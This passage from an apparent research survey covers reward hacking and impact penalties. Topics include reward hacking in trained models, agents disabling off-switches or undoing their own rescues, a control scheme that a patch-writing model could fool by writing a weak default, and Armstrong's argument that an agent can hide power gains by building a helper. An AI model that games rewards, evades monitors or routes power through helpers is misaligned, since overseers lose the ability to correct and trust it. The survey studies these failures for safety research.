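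Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015 that every Russian project destroying HFC-23 or SF6 for credits had increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the extra gas. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from about 2 percent of production to 16.9 percent. For each 100 tonnes of SF6 produced, destroying all the waste would have earned about 48,000 credits at the old waste rate and 404,000 at the new one.

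Neither study was a controlled experiment, and a plant's waste rate can also change because of ageing equipment or a new process. But those causes wouldn't explain why waste rates at several plants changed in line with the crediting rules, including drops when credits weren't available.

To fix this, Schneider proposed a strict fixed benchmark for the HFC-23 baseline. With a benchmark of 1 percent, a plant that makes 100 tonnes of refrigerant has a baseline of 1 tonne whether it produces 1 tonne of HFC-23 or 3, so producing the extra 2 tonnes earns nothing. The rules had already capped creditable waste at 3 percent, and in 2011 the UN board in charge lowered the rate to 1 percent. The baseline still rises with the amount of refrigerant made, so creditable production needs a limit as well.

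### How far the comparison with trained models goes

A reference time measured in advance works like the plants' fixed benchmark and leaves a similar gap. The plants could still change how much they produced. In *CUDA-L1*, the model learned to shrink the problem, for instance by processing fewer inputs at a time, and so finished sooner. The programmer also has to fix the size of the task.

The reward used by Dai and colleagues also resembles Lazear's remedy of a smaller prize, because it caps what a kernel can earn for speed. A correct kernel earns 1 point, or 3 if it is more than 5 percent faster than both of two reference versions. They chose this scheme because rewarding raw speed-ups favoured easy tasks, but it also means that slowing the references enormously earns no more than slowing them just enough to pass the threshold. The agent still has some incentive to slow them, since a kernel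 that only ties with both references could gain 2 points if each took just over 5 percent longer.

Models also respond to how much effort cheating takes compared with honest work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* included harder versions of its tasks, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder versions, and o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent.

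The studies of people are a poor guide to how often a model will find such an exploit. A plant manager can work out what the crediting rules reward by reading them, but training reinforces only what a model tries. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' 49 attempts never tried slowing the reference. However, a model in training may make many thousands of attempts, and if the reward is the raw speed-up, a single score of 93,862 would outweigh thousands of legitimate results.

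People also hold back for reasons that a model may not share. In a 2011 laboratory experiment by Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch, participants sabotaged each other less when the instructions called it "sabotage". Models often describe their exploits as ordinary efficiency. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72 percent of their exploits, typically presenting the shortcut as the practical choice. Instructions in the prompt weren't enough to stop Li and colleagues' model from hiding work on other streams, so they had to correct the timer.

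Finally, people respond to sabotage. The students in the envelope experiment worked less because they expected unfair ratings, which added to the damage. A rival in training can also adapt to sabotage, but a reference program can't respond, so slowing it corrupts the score and does no further harm.

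## How does the comparison state in an impact penalty change behaviour?

If an impact penalty measures change from the wrong comparison state, the agent can reduce the penalty by doing harm. In small simulated worlds, agents have taken food from a diner, and have rescued a vase and then put it back where it would break. Each of the three usual comparison states prevents some failures and causes others.

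### Measuring impact

A designer can usually say what a robot should do, but can't list everything it should leave alone. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nothing in its reward mentions vases. Researchers call such unwanted changes side effects. An impact penalty covers them with one general term, so the agent's score at each step is

reward − λ d(s, s′)

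where s is the current state, s′ is the comparison state, d is a measure of the distance between them and λ is the weight.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind give the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the robot walks round a vase because the detour loses little reward, but still breaks the eggs because the omelette brings a large reward.

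One way to measure the distance is by how hard it would be for the agent to get back to s′. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is γᴺ if the quickest route takes N steps and 0 if there is no route. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73. The simplest distance, 1 − R(s; s′), reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

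Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which looks at all the states in the set S of possible states:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with s′. Suppose a robot can stand in 25 places in a room with two vases, each whole or broken. That makes 100 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are whole. Without discounting (γ = 1), breaking one vase puts 50 states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both puts 75 out of reach, so the penalty is 0.75.

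Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), scores action a in state s as

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on goal i after taking action a. Suppose the Qᵢ values for three goals are 10, 20 and 10 after doing nothing, and 10, 14 and 12 after the action. The absolute changes add up to 8, which is 0.2 of the do-nothing total of 40. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for the action is 0.13.

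Relative reachability penalises only losses in what the agent can do, while AUP also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, hiding from its operators increases what it can do, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Both methods measure impact by changes in the agent's own options. Breaking a vase is penalised because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. A change that leaves all the agent's options the same incurs no penalty, whatever it does to other people. An agent may also be able to hide a gain in power by acting through a helper.

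### Three comparison states

The simplest comparison is with the starting state. This works if only the agent changes anything. Otherwise the penalty also rises when other people act, and the agent can lower it by stopping them, which researchers call interference. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without knocking the dish off the belt. But once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, which raises the penalty. The agent therefore knocks the dish off the belt before the person can eat.

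Comparing with inaction from the start avoids this, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent never acted. But the comparison also counts the results that the designer asked for as impacts. Suppose an agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent can collect its reward and then lower the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own effects to lower the penalty is called offsetting.

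Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the state the agent has already reached. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase, and putting it back would add a second penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for this reason and because it never penalizes doing nothing.

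However, stepwise inaction is the only one of the three comparison states that the agent's earlier actions can change. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it lands, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so there is no difference to penalize.

The usual remedy is to simulate the world forward from both states (a rollout), with the agent doing nothing more in either, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, which misses any effect that comes after it. Krakovna and colleagues average the comparison over all later steps, with less weight on distant ones.

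### One vase, four penalties

Suppose a robot earns 10 for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it over the edge. The run lasts 20 steps, and the robot can lift the vase at step 1 and put it back at step 2. The penalty is 1 at each step where the vase's fate (whole or broken, if the robot does nothing more) differs from the comparison. For the starting state, the comparison is a whole vase. The version without rollouts uses the vase's present condition instead of its fate. With λ = 0.3, the total scores are:

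| Comparison state | Do nothing | Lift and keep | Lift and put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −6 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Inaction from the start | 0 | 4 | 9.7 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 0 | 9.7 | 9.4 |

When the comparison state is inaction from the start, the robot receives a penalty of 0.3 at each of 20 steps if it keeps the vase, but only at the first step if it puts the vase back. It gets its 10 points either way, so it scores highest by putting the vase back and letting it break. This meets the exploitation condition because the robot gives up no reward, lowers the measured impact by 19 and causes the damage it was supposed to prevent.

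Comparing against the starting state gives the right result here, but doing nothing scores −6, so the robot would lift the vase even without a reward for it. If the belt carried someone's lunch, lifting it off would be interference.

Without rollouts, the stepwise penalty is zero for both plans, because neither lifting the vase nor putting it back breaks it immediately. With rollouts, each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break adds a penalty of 0.3, so keeping the vase scores higher.

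### Gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions in gridworlds, toy environments made of a few squares. Besides the sushi and vase tests, they used one in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the side.

They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, repeated this with 20 random seeds, and scored it on a hidden measure where 1 is the behaviour they wanted and 0 is the unsafe behaviour. With discounted relative reachability as the distance, the results were:

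| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | Passes | 0 | Passes |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In the sushi and vase tests, agents without any penalty mostly behaved well, so the penalty caused the failures. The penalty prevented harm only in the box test. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues picked the weight that did best on the hidden measure, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the failures. A designer who can't measure side effects directly couldn't choose the weight this way.

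The distance measure also affects behaviour. The simple distance, 1 − R(s; s′), failed the box test with every comparison state, because both ways of pushing the box are irreversible. Undiscounted relative reachability passed the vase test even when the comparison state was inaction from the start. An agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back, so it has lost no options and incurs no penalty to offset.

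Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds, using AUP with 30 random goals:

| Agent | Crate pushed into corner | Person bumped into | Off-switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Person's pallet blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inaction from the start | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
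| Stepwise, no rollouts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The off-switch test shows how rollouts change the penalty. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of γ = 0.996. That goal has a value of 250 if the agent disables the switch at once, and 249 if it waits one step, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 1 before rescaling, while a rollout that compares against actual shutdown gives 250.

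The two groups got different results when they used the starting state as the comparison in this test. Krakovna and colleagues found that their agents left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent did so only when λ was above 1, so the difference may come from the weights. When λ is above 1, Turner and colleagues' agent also never finishes its task, because ending an episode reduces the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. This incurs a penalty of exactly λ, which exceeds the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

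The successful agents had perfect models of their worlds and planned nine steps ahead. Few real agents have such a model, and without one they cannot produce reliable rollouts.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a much larger test from Conway's Game of Life. In this game, an empty cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns earn it no points, but they are fragile, and the damage to them measures its side effects.

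Small disturbances in SafeLife can spread unpredictably, so a single run without the agent is a poor baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley instead average over 1,000 later states, with and without the agent's actions, and measure how far the density of green cells has shifted. They use this measure only to evaluate agents, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

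Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried stepwise AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, and raising that number became the only auxiliary goal. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state:

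| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
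| Build patterns, with random growth | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent acts, so the starting state is close to what inaction would produce. In the last task, new cells keep appearing at random, and the agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically, as one would expect if the penalty kept rising whatever the agent did. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison state, though, because the two penalties also measure distance differently.

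Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight at a time. In another experiment with a new level every episode, AUP still caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

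### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from one reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want something else done in the same place. Their agent earns a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state. The bonus is an average over these tasks, and a task that would take n steps contributes γⁿ.

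On its own, this bonus rewards interference, because saving the sushi keeps future tasks involving sushi possible. The researchers therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start, and pay only when both agents have reached the goal. If the second agent would need n′ steps, the task is worth

γ^max(n, n′)

With γ = 0.9 and a reference agent that needs two steps to reach the goal (n′ = 2), an agent that needs four steps gets 0.66, and one that needs one or two gets 0.81. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, both get 0, so saving the sushi earns nothing. In a world without chance events, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start. Krakovna and colleagues proved that doing nothing earns the largest possible bonus in such a world.

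Chance events complicate the comparison. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a visitor walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor when this happens, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when it doesn't. That requires knowing what would have happened in this particular run, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to find that out outside a simulator.

In the gridworlds where the bonus could be computed exactly, the agent caused no side effects and didn't interfere. A neural network that estimated the bonus was less reliable. With the second agent included, interference in the sushi test fell from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. In the largest puzzle, with three boxes, the agent still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus.

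### When undoing an effect is right

Krakovna and colleagues chose inaction from the start as the comparison state for this method because some offsetting is useful. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty with rollouts applies to the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, because the door stays open in the rollout. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty and closing it doesn't remove the first one. With inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the comparison state, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

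Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on its belt are both offsetting, but opening the door was only a means to an end, while saving the vase was the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to capture this distinction, by giving reward in every state where the task is complete. If the robot in the earlier example received a reward of 1 for each step the vase was off the belt, keeping it off would score 20 − 6 = 14 and putting it back would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

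Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give three objections to this repair. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. Many tasks have no single moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They propose instead using a causal diagram to let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal, but leave open how this would work for tasks without a goal state.

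In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the agent compares a whole plan with doing nothing over the same limited number of steps. The agent would then close a door it had just gone through, but it wouldn't undo changes made long ago, which other people may have come to rely on. The penalty would still not count effects that appear after the plan ends.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

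Inaction is a poor standard when an agent is already in control of something. If a self-driving car does nothing on a bend, it crashes, yet the stepwise penalty for letting go of the wheel is still zero, as Wainwright and Eckersley point out. Krakovna and colleagues had noted earlier that the car also wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee, since a crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to define such a default for each task.

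Rollouts have a similar weakness, because they simulate the agent taking one action and then doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jumping robot that can't prepare to land in the rollout, so the penalty counts a fall the robot would have avoided. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

Other problems remain whichever comparison state the designer picks. In a chaotic world, even a small movement eventually changes the weather, so nearly every action has a large measured impact. The agent then does nothing, unless the designer makes λ so small that real harm also incurs little penalty. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of comparing two particular histories, much as SafeLife's grading does.

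A measure of how much has changed also doesn't show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. This penalty may favour a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. AUP can account for such differences if the designer picks suitable auxiliary goals, but then the designer is again listing what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

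Turner and colleagues suggest finding the penalty weight λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values can be very narrow. If only weights between 0.6 and 0.7 work, a designer who lowers λ from 1 to 0.5 moves straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes damage.

### Overseers' scores in place of values

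These methods need a description of the world's state, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that this makes them hard to apply to advanced agents, which work in settings that no one can observe completely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, avoids the need for such a description. It keeps the form of AUP but replaces the values Qᵢ with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default a₀, and the system picks the action with the highest

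U(a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U(a) is the main agent's own rating of the action and qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score. The default action plays the part of stepwise inaction.

The system also adjusts λ as it goes. After each action it observes a loss between 0 and 1, and adds η(loss − α) to λ, where α is the rate of bad outcomes that the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss over T actions is at most

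α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the first weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the system always chooses the default. If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the extra term after 300 actions is 11/300, or 3.7 percentage points.

The proof assumes that the default action is always harmless, that every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer, and that the system observes the true loss. It doesn't require good overseers, since poor ones only make the system fall back on the default more often. The guarantee concerns the long-run rate, so Overman and Bayati don't recommend the method for rare catastrophes.

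In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, it was secretly told to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The quickest patch was the default. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

| Rule | Patches chosen with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
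| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets but gave up much of the stronger agent's ability. The choice of default had little effect on the rate, because λ adjusted to each default. At a target of 10 percent, four ways of choosing the default gave rates between 9.8 and 11.1 percent.

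The experimenters knew which patches they had sabotaged, so the system always received the true loss. In real use, an undetected vulnerability would count as a success and lower λ. If reviewers missed half the vulnerabilities, a measured rate of 5 percent would mean a true rate of 10 percent.

The agent can also influence the scores, since it writes every patch, including the default. If all ten overseers give an honest default 0.9 and a sabotaged patch 0.5, the differences add up to 4. If the agent instead writes a sloppy default that also scores 0.5, they add up to 0, and the sabotaged patch carries no penalty at any λ. If the agent makes the default itself harmful, falling back on it no longer helps. The agent has a reason to adjust the default's score even when its work is honest, because the penalty is the same whether the overseers score a patch above or below the default by a given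 amount. The experiments don't test any of this, because Overman and Bayati always asked for an honest default and didn't train the agent against the overseers.

Other recent work on language-model agents mostly restricts or measures side effects without subtracting them from a reward. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark a software tool as read-only or destructive, and a system called POLAR that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. Such a block resembles the early reachability penalties, but it doesn't need a comparison state. The labels are only advisory, and each describes a tool in general, not the effect of a particular use.

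*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will accept a loss to avoid killing animals in their way. It shows the agent both the animal and the size of the loss, and every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings, a quantity related to the one AUP preserves. It uses the measure only for evaluation and warns that agents trained to raise it might learn to game it.

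## Can a helper hide an agent's gain in power from an impact penalty?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) limits an agent's power by penalising changes in how well that agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. In theory, the agent can avoid the limit by building a second agent that the penalty doesn't cover. No experiments seem to have tested this, and a revised penalty from AUP's lead author only partly fixed the loophole.

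### The argument in steps

Stuart Armstrong made the case in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). It has five premises:

1. The penalty depends on the most that this particular agent could earn on an auxiliary goal if it started pursuing that goal now.
2. The agent can build a helper, which Armstrong calls a subagent, and can decide how the helper will react to anything the agent does.
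3. The helper has the same main goal, and the agent gets its reward whichever of them achieves it.
4. The agent programs the helper so that, if the agent ever did pursue an auxiliary goal, the helper would assist or obstruct it just enough to keep its measured ability at the comparison level.
5. The agent never does pursue an auxiliary goal, so the helper is free to do other things.

The penalty then stays low no matter how powerful the helper becomes. Here B falls while H rises, as when the mopping robot covers its sensor.

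### The red button

Armstrong's example is a gridworld in which the agent earns its main reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. A reward of 1 that is n turns away is worth γⁿ. The agent starts eight turns from the red button, so its measured ability is γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ = 0.9.

Suppose a heavy penalty applies whenever this ability rises above 0.43, its value if the agent had never acted. The short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one, where the agent would be one turn away from the red button and its ability would be 0.9. The agent therefore takes a winding corridor instead. This route takes 28 turns, so the agent's reward is worth only γ²⁸, about 0.05.

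The agent also has the parts for a second robot within reach, and this helper can get to the blue button by the short corridor in nine turns. If building the helper takes five turns, the reward is worth γ¹⁴, about 0.23. When the helper passes the red button, it could press that button on the next turn. But the penalty measures only the first agent's ability to press it, and that agent is still eight turns away, so measured ability stays at 0.43. Building the helper is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

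The agent has to give up some control for this to work. If the helper obeyed when the agent shouted "go south", the agent could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its own measured ability would be 0.9.

In an earlier example, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, the helper gains an obvious kind of power. Any robot that enters one of several glowing alcoves can teleport from then on, and teleporting is the only way to reach the red button. To avoid the penalty, the agent zigzags down a long corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove. With a helper, it can stand still while the helper enters an alcove and teleports to the blue button.

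### Which comparison states fail

Armstrong's conclusions depend on what the penalty measures and on the comparison state:

| The penalty applies to | Stepwise inaction | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Fails | Works |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Fails | Works |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Fails | Mostly fails |

Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing forever. Stepwise inaction compares the effect of the agent's action with the effect of doing nothing. These are now the same, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

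Rollouts, which simulate the agent doing nothing for some time, help somewhat. The agent does nothing throughout the rollout, so the helper can't distinguish the simulation from reality, and its future behaviour shows up in the rollout. This has the same effect as comparing with inaction from the moment the agent builds the helper, so the last column of the table applies. If the rollout simulates some other policy, the helper can evade the penalty by behaving well only while the agent follows that policy.

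Gains and losses differ because the agent and its helper together can achieve at least as much as the agent can alone, given how the helper would react. A penalty that stops the agent's own ability from falling too low therefore does the same for the pair's ability. But a penalty on gains limits only what the agent can do alone, not what the pair can do. In the red-button example, the agent's ability is 0.43 while the pair's reaches 0.9.

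Armstrong illustrates losses with an agent that is 15 turns from the red button and must give its own legs to the helper. Its ability to reach the button would then fall from γ¹⁵, about 0.21, to zero, and it would be penalised unless it built a helper that still obeyed it. Building a helper therefore doesn't defeat relative reachability, which penalises only losses, when the comparison is inaction from the start. AUP penalises both gains and losses, and the helper removes most of its penalty on gains, which was meant to limit power.

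The penalty still has some effect, because it keeps the helper from doing what the auxiliary goal rewards. If the red button lay across the short corridor, the agent could earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting for the helper to step on it, so the agent's measured ability would rise towards 1 as the helper approached. The helper must keep off the button, though it may stand next to it. The penalty now limits only what the helper actually does, although it was meant to limit what the agent could do.

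### Does building the helper cost anything?

Building a helper usually changes what an agent can do, so under AUP the agent has to build it carefully to keep the penalty low. Armstrong's agent assembles the body without legs, fixes the program permanently and adds the legs last. A helper that the agent could still reprogram might itself count as a gain in ability. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could probably find such a sequence in general, but the examples prove this only for simple worlds. The penalty doesn't have to be zero, because most useful plans incur some penalty and the helper only has to offer a better balance of reward and penalty than the alternatives.

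In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, Victoria Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary goals that a helper would be bound to affect. For example, one goal could reward reaching any state except the one the agent is in before it builds the helper. If the agent builds nothing, the rollout stays in that state and gets no reward. A working helper soon changes the state, so the agent is penalized for building it.

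Armstrong replied that this penalty must also be larger than the penalty for any safe and useful plan. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and pointed out another reason to build a helper. Stepwise penalties with rollouts can apply repeatedly to an agent's routine actions, such as steering round each bend in a road, but they stop once a helper does the work.

### Locking out its own actions

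An agent can use the same trick without a helper. AUP measures what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower the penalty by making some of its own future actions impossible.

In another of Armstrong's gridworlds, the agent starts 8 squares from a blue button and 7 from a red one, and the direct route to the blue button passes within 3 squares of the red one. Suppose the blue button gives a reward of 2, the red one gives 1, γ is 0.9 and the penalty has a weight of 1. Under stepwise AUP, the direct route yields a discounted reward of 0.86 minus penalties of 0.50, which leaves 0.36.

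Suppose the agent can first block itself from moving south for 31 turns, which keeps it away from the red button. The block incurs a single penalty of 0.45, and the agent can then walk to the blue button without further penalty. Its total is 0.41. The direct route never goes south to the red button, so the block changes only the measurement.

### Turner's revised penalty

Alexander Turner, the lead author of AUP, published a revised penalty three days after Armstrong's illustrated post. Turner accepted that a very capable agent could find ways to become better at its own goal without becoming measurably better at a separate auxiliary one. He therefore made the agent's main reward, R, the only auxiliary goal. The penalty for action a in state s became

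λ max(V(s′) − V(s″), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is the most the agent could earn on R from a given state. The state s′ follows action a, and s″ follows doing nothing. (If chance plays a part, the formula averages over the possible next states.) Q(s, ∅) is the most the agent could earn if it did nothing for one turn, so the denominator is how much the agent would lose by pausing for that turn. The formula penalises only increases, and it leaves out the immediate reward so that the agent isn't penalised for collecting it.

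Turner argues that because the agent maximises R minus a penalty that is never negative, the most it can earn on that objective can't exceed the most it could earn on R alone. If the penalty keeps V down, it also limits what the agent can achieve. A helper that held V down would have to hold back the agent's progress on its main goal too, which would defeat the helper's purpose.

This defeats the red-button trick. When a helper is about to press the blue button, the agent can earn R just by waiting, so V includes the helper's work. But Turner's inequality concerns the level of V, while the formula penalises only the difference between acting and pausing. Armstrong, developing a point first made by the commenter Ofer, showed how an agent could eliminate that difference.

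Suppose a helper is worth 100 from the turn it starts work, γ is 0.9, and the agent can finish building it now or after a one-turn pause. On the next turn, V is 100 if the agent finishes now and 90 if it pauses, and the formula penalises the gap of 10. But the agent could program the helper to waste its first turn if it is finished now and to start at once if it is finished after the pause. V is then 90 either way, so the agent incurs no penalty for finishing the helper, and it incurs none later because it does nothing from then on.

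To use the trick, the agent gives up one turn of the helper's work. The trick also requires some other plan to be slightly better than building the helper. Otherwise pausing would be one of the best choices and the denominator would be zero, and under Turner's rule the agent would then do nothing.

Turner largely agreed with Armstrong's objection and listed it as an open problem. He still expected someone to solve it, because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable.

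### Other objections to the revision

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether an ideal agent's ability to pursue its own goal can grow at all. In a world without chance events, a perfect planner knows from the start everything it will achieve, so nothing it does improves its prospects. Shah also thought separate auxiliary goals measured power well, though imperfectly, and that the revision gave up this advantage.

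Turner answered that people understand the idea well enough in ordinary life. For example, an owner can tell a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing the factory's capacity. Shah replied that it wasn't clear what would count as increasing capacity, and asked whether repairing a broken machine, making staff work longer hours or switching to a better source of steel would.

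Krakovna's main objection was that the revised penalty no longer prevents side effects. She imagined an AI whose job is to design new viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would apply to reading biology textbooks, which makes the AI better at its job, but not to letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, which doesn't help it design viruses. She also expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to maximise its reward, depending on λ.

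Turner conceded that the revision would do badly in environments like SafeLife, and that the equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. He had designed them for superintelligent systems, in which he considered power-seeking the main danger. Krakovna also doubted that power-seeking was the main danger, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world.

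Turner had tried the revised penalty only in the off-switch gridworld, where an agent can't build a helper. The agent with the revised penalty disabled its off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while an agent with the original penalty did so at any λ up to 1.

### Penalties that refer to no particular agent

Another option, which Armstrong's table suggests, is to measure changes in the world regardless of who causes them. An earlier proposal of his, nicknamed "twenty billion questions", compares the expected values of a huge number of variables with what they would have been without the agent. It counts a helper's effects just as much as the agent's own, so building a helper brings no advantage.

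This works only if the penalty compares the world with how it would have been had the agent never acted. That comparison also gives an agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt a reason to put it back. The method also limits only what actually happens, so the helper could still learn to teleport as long as the measured variables stayed the same. A long enough list of variables might prevent this, but Armstrong thinks it would probably stop the agent from doing anything at all.

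A shorter list requires someone to decide which changes matter. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

A designer could instead add the helper's abilities to the agent's. That requires a general definition of a helper, and Armstrong doubts that one exists. A boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the blue button does the same job as a simple robot, but it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it tried to reach the red one. Counting everyone's abilities would remove the need for a definition, but the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

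### An argument about ideal planners

Armstrong's argument assumes an ideal planner that can calculate its own penalty, predict its helper perfectly and program the helper for situations that will never arise. It shows that building a helper can be the best plan under the penalty, but not that a trained agent would find that plan.

No published experiment appears to have tested this. In 2020 Turner suggested building Armstrong's gridworld as a project for newcomers to the field, and Krakovna believed Armstrong was already working on one. The AUP gridworld experiments in the previous section couldn't have revealed the problem, because their agents had no parts to build a helper with. The agents also planned only nine steps ahead, and in the red-button world the helper, once built, needs nine turns just to reach the blue button.

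Turner has since added a note to his post saying it was wrong to treat a reward as an agent's goal. In his later view, rewards shape what a system learns during training, and the system may not end up seeking reward. If so, a loophole that maximises the penalised reward matters less, unless training reinforces the steps that lead to it.

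## Can measured KL fall while the model moves away from its reference?

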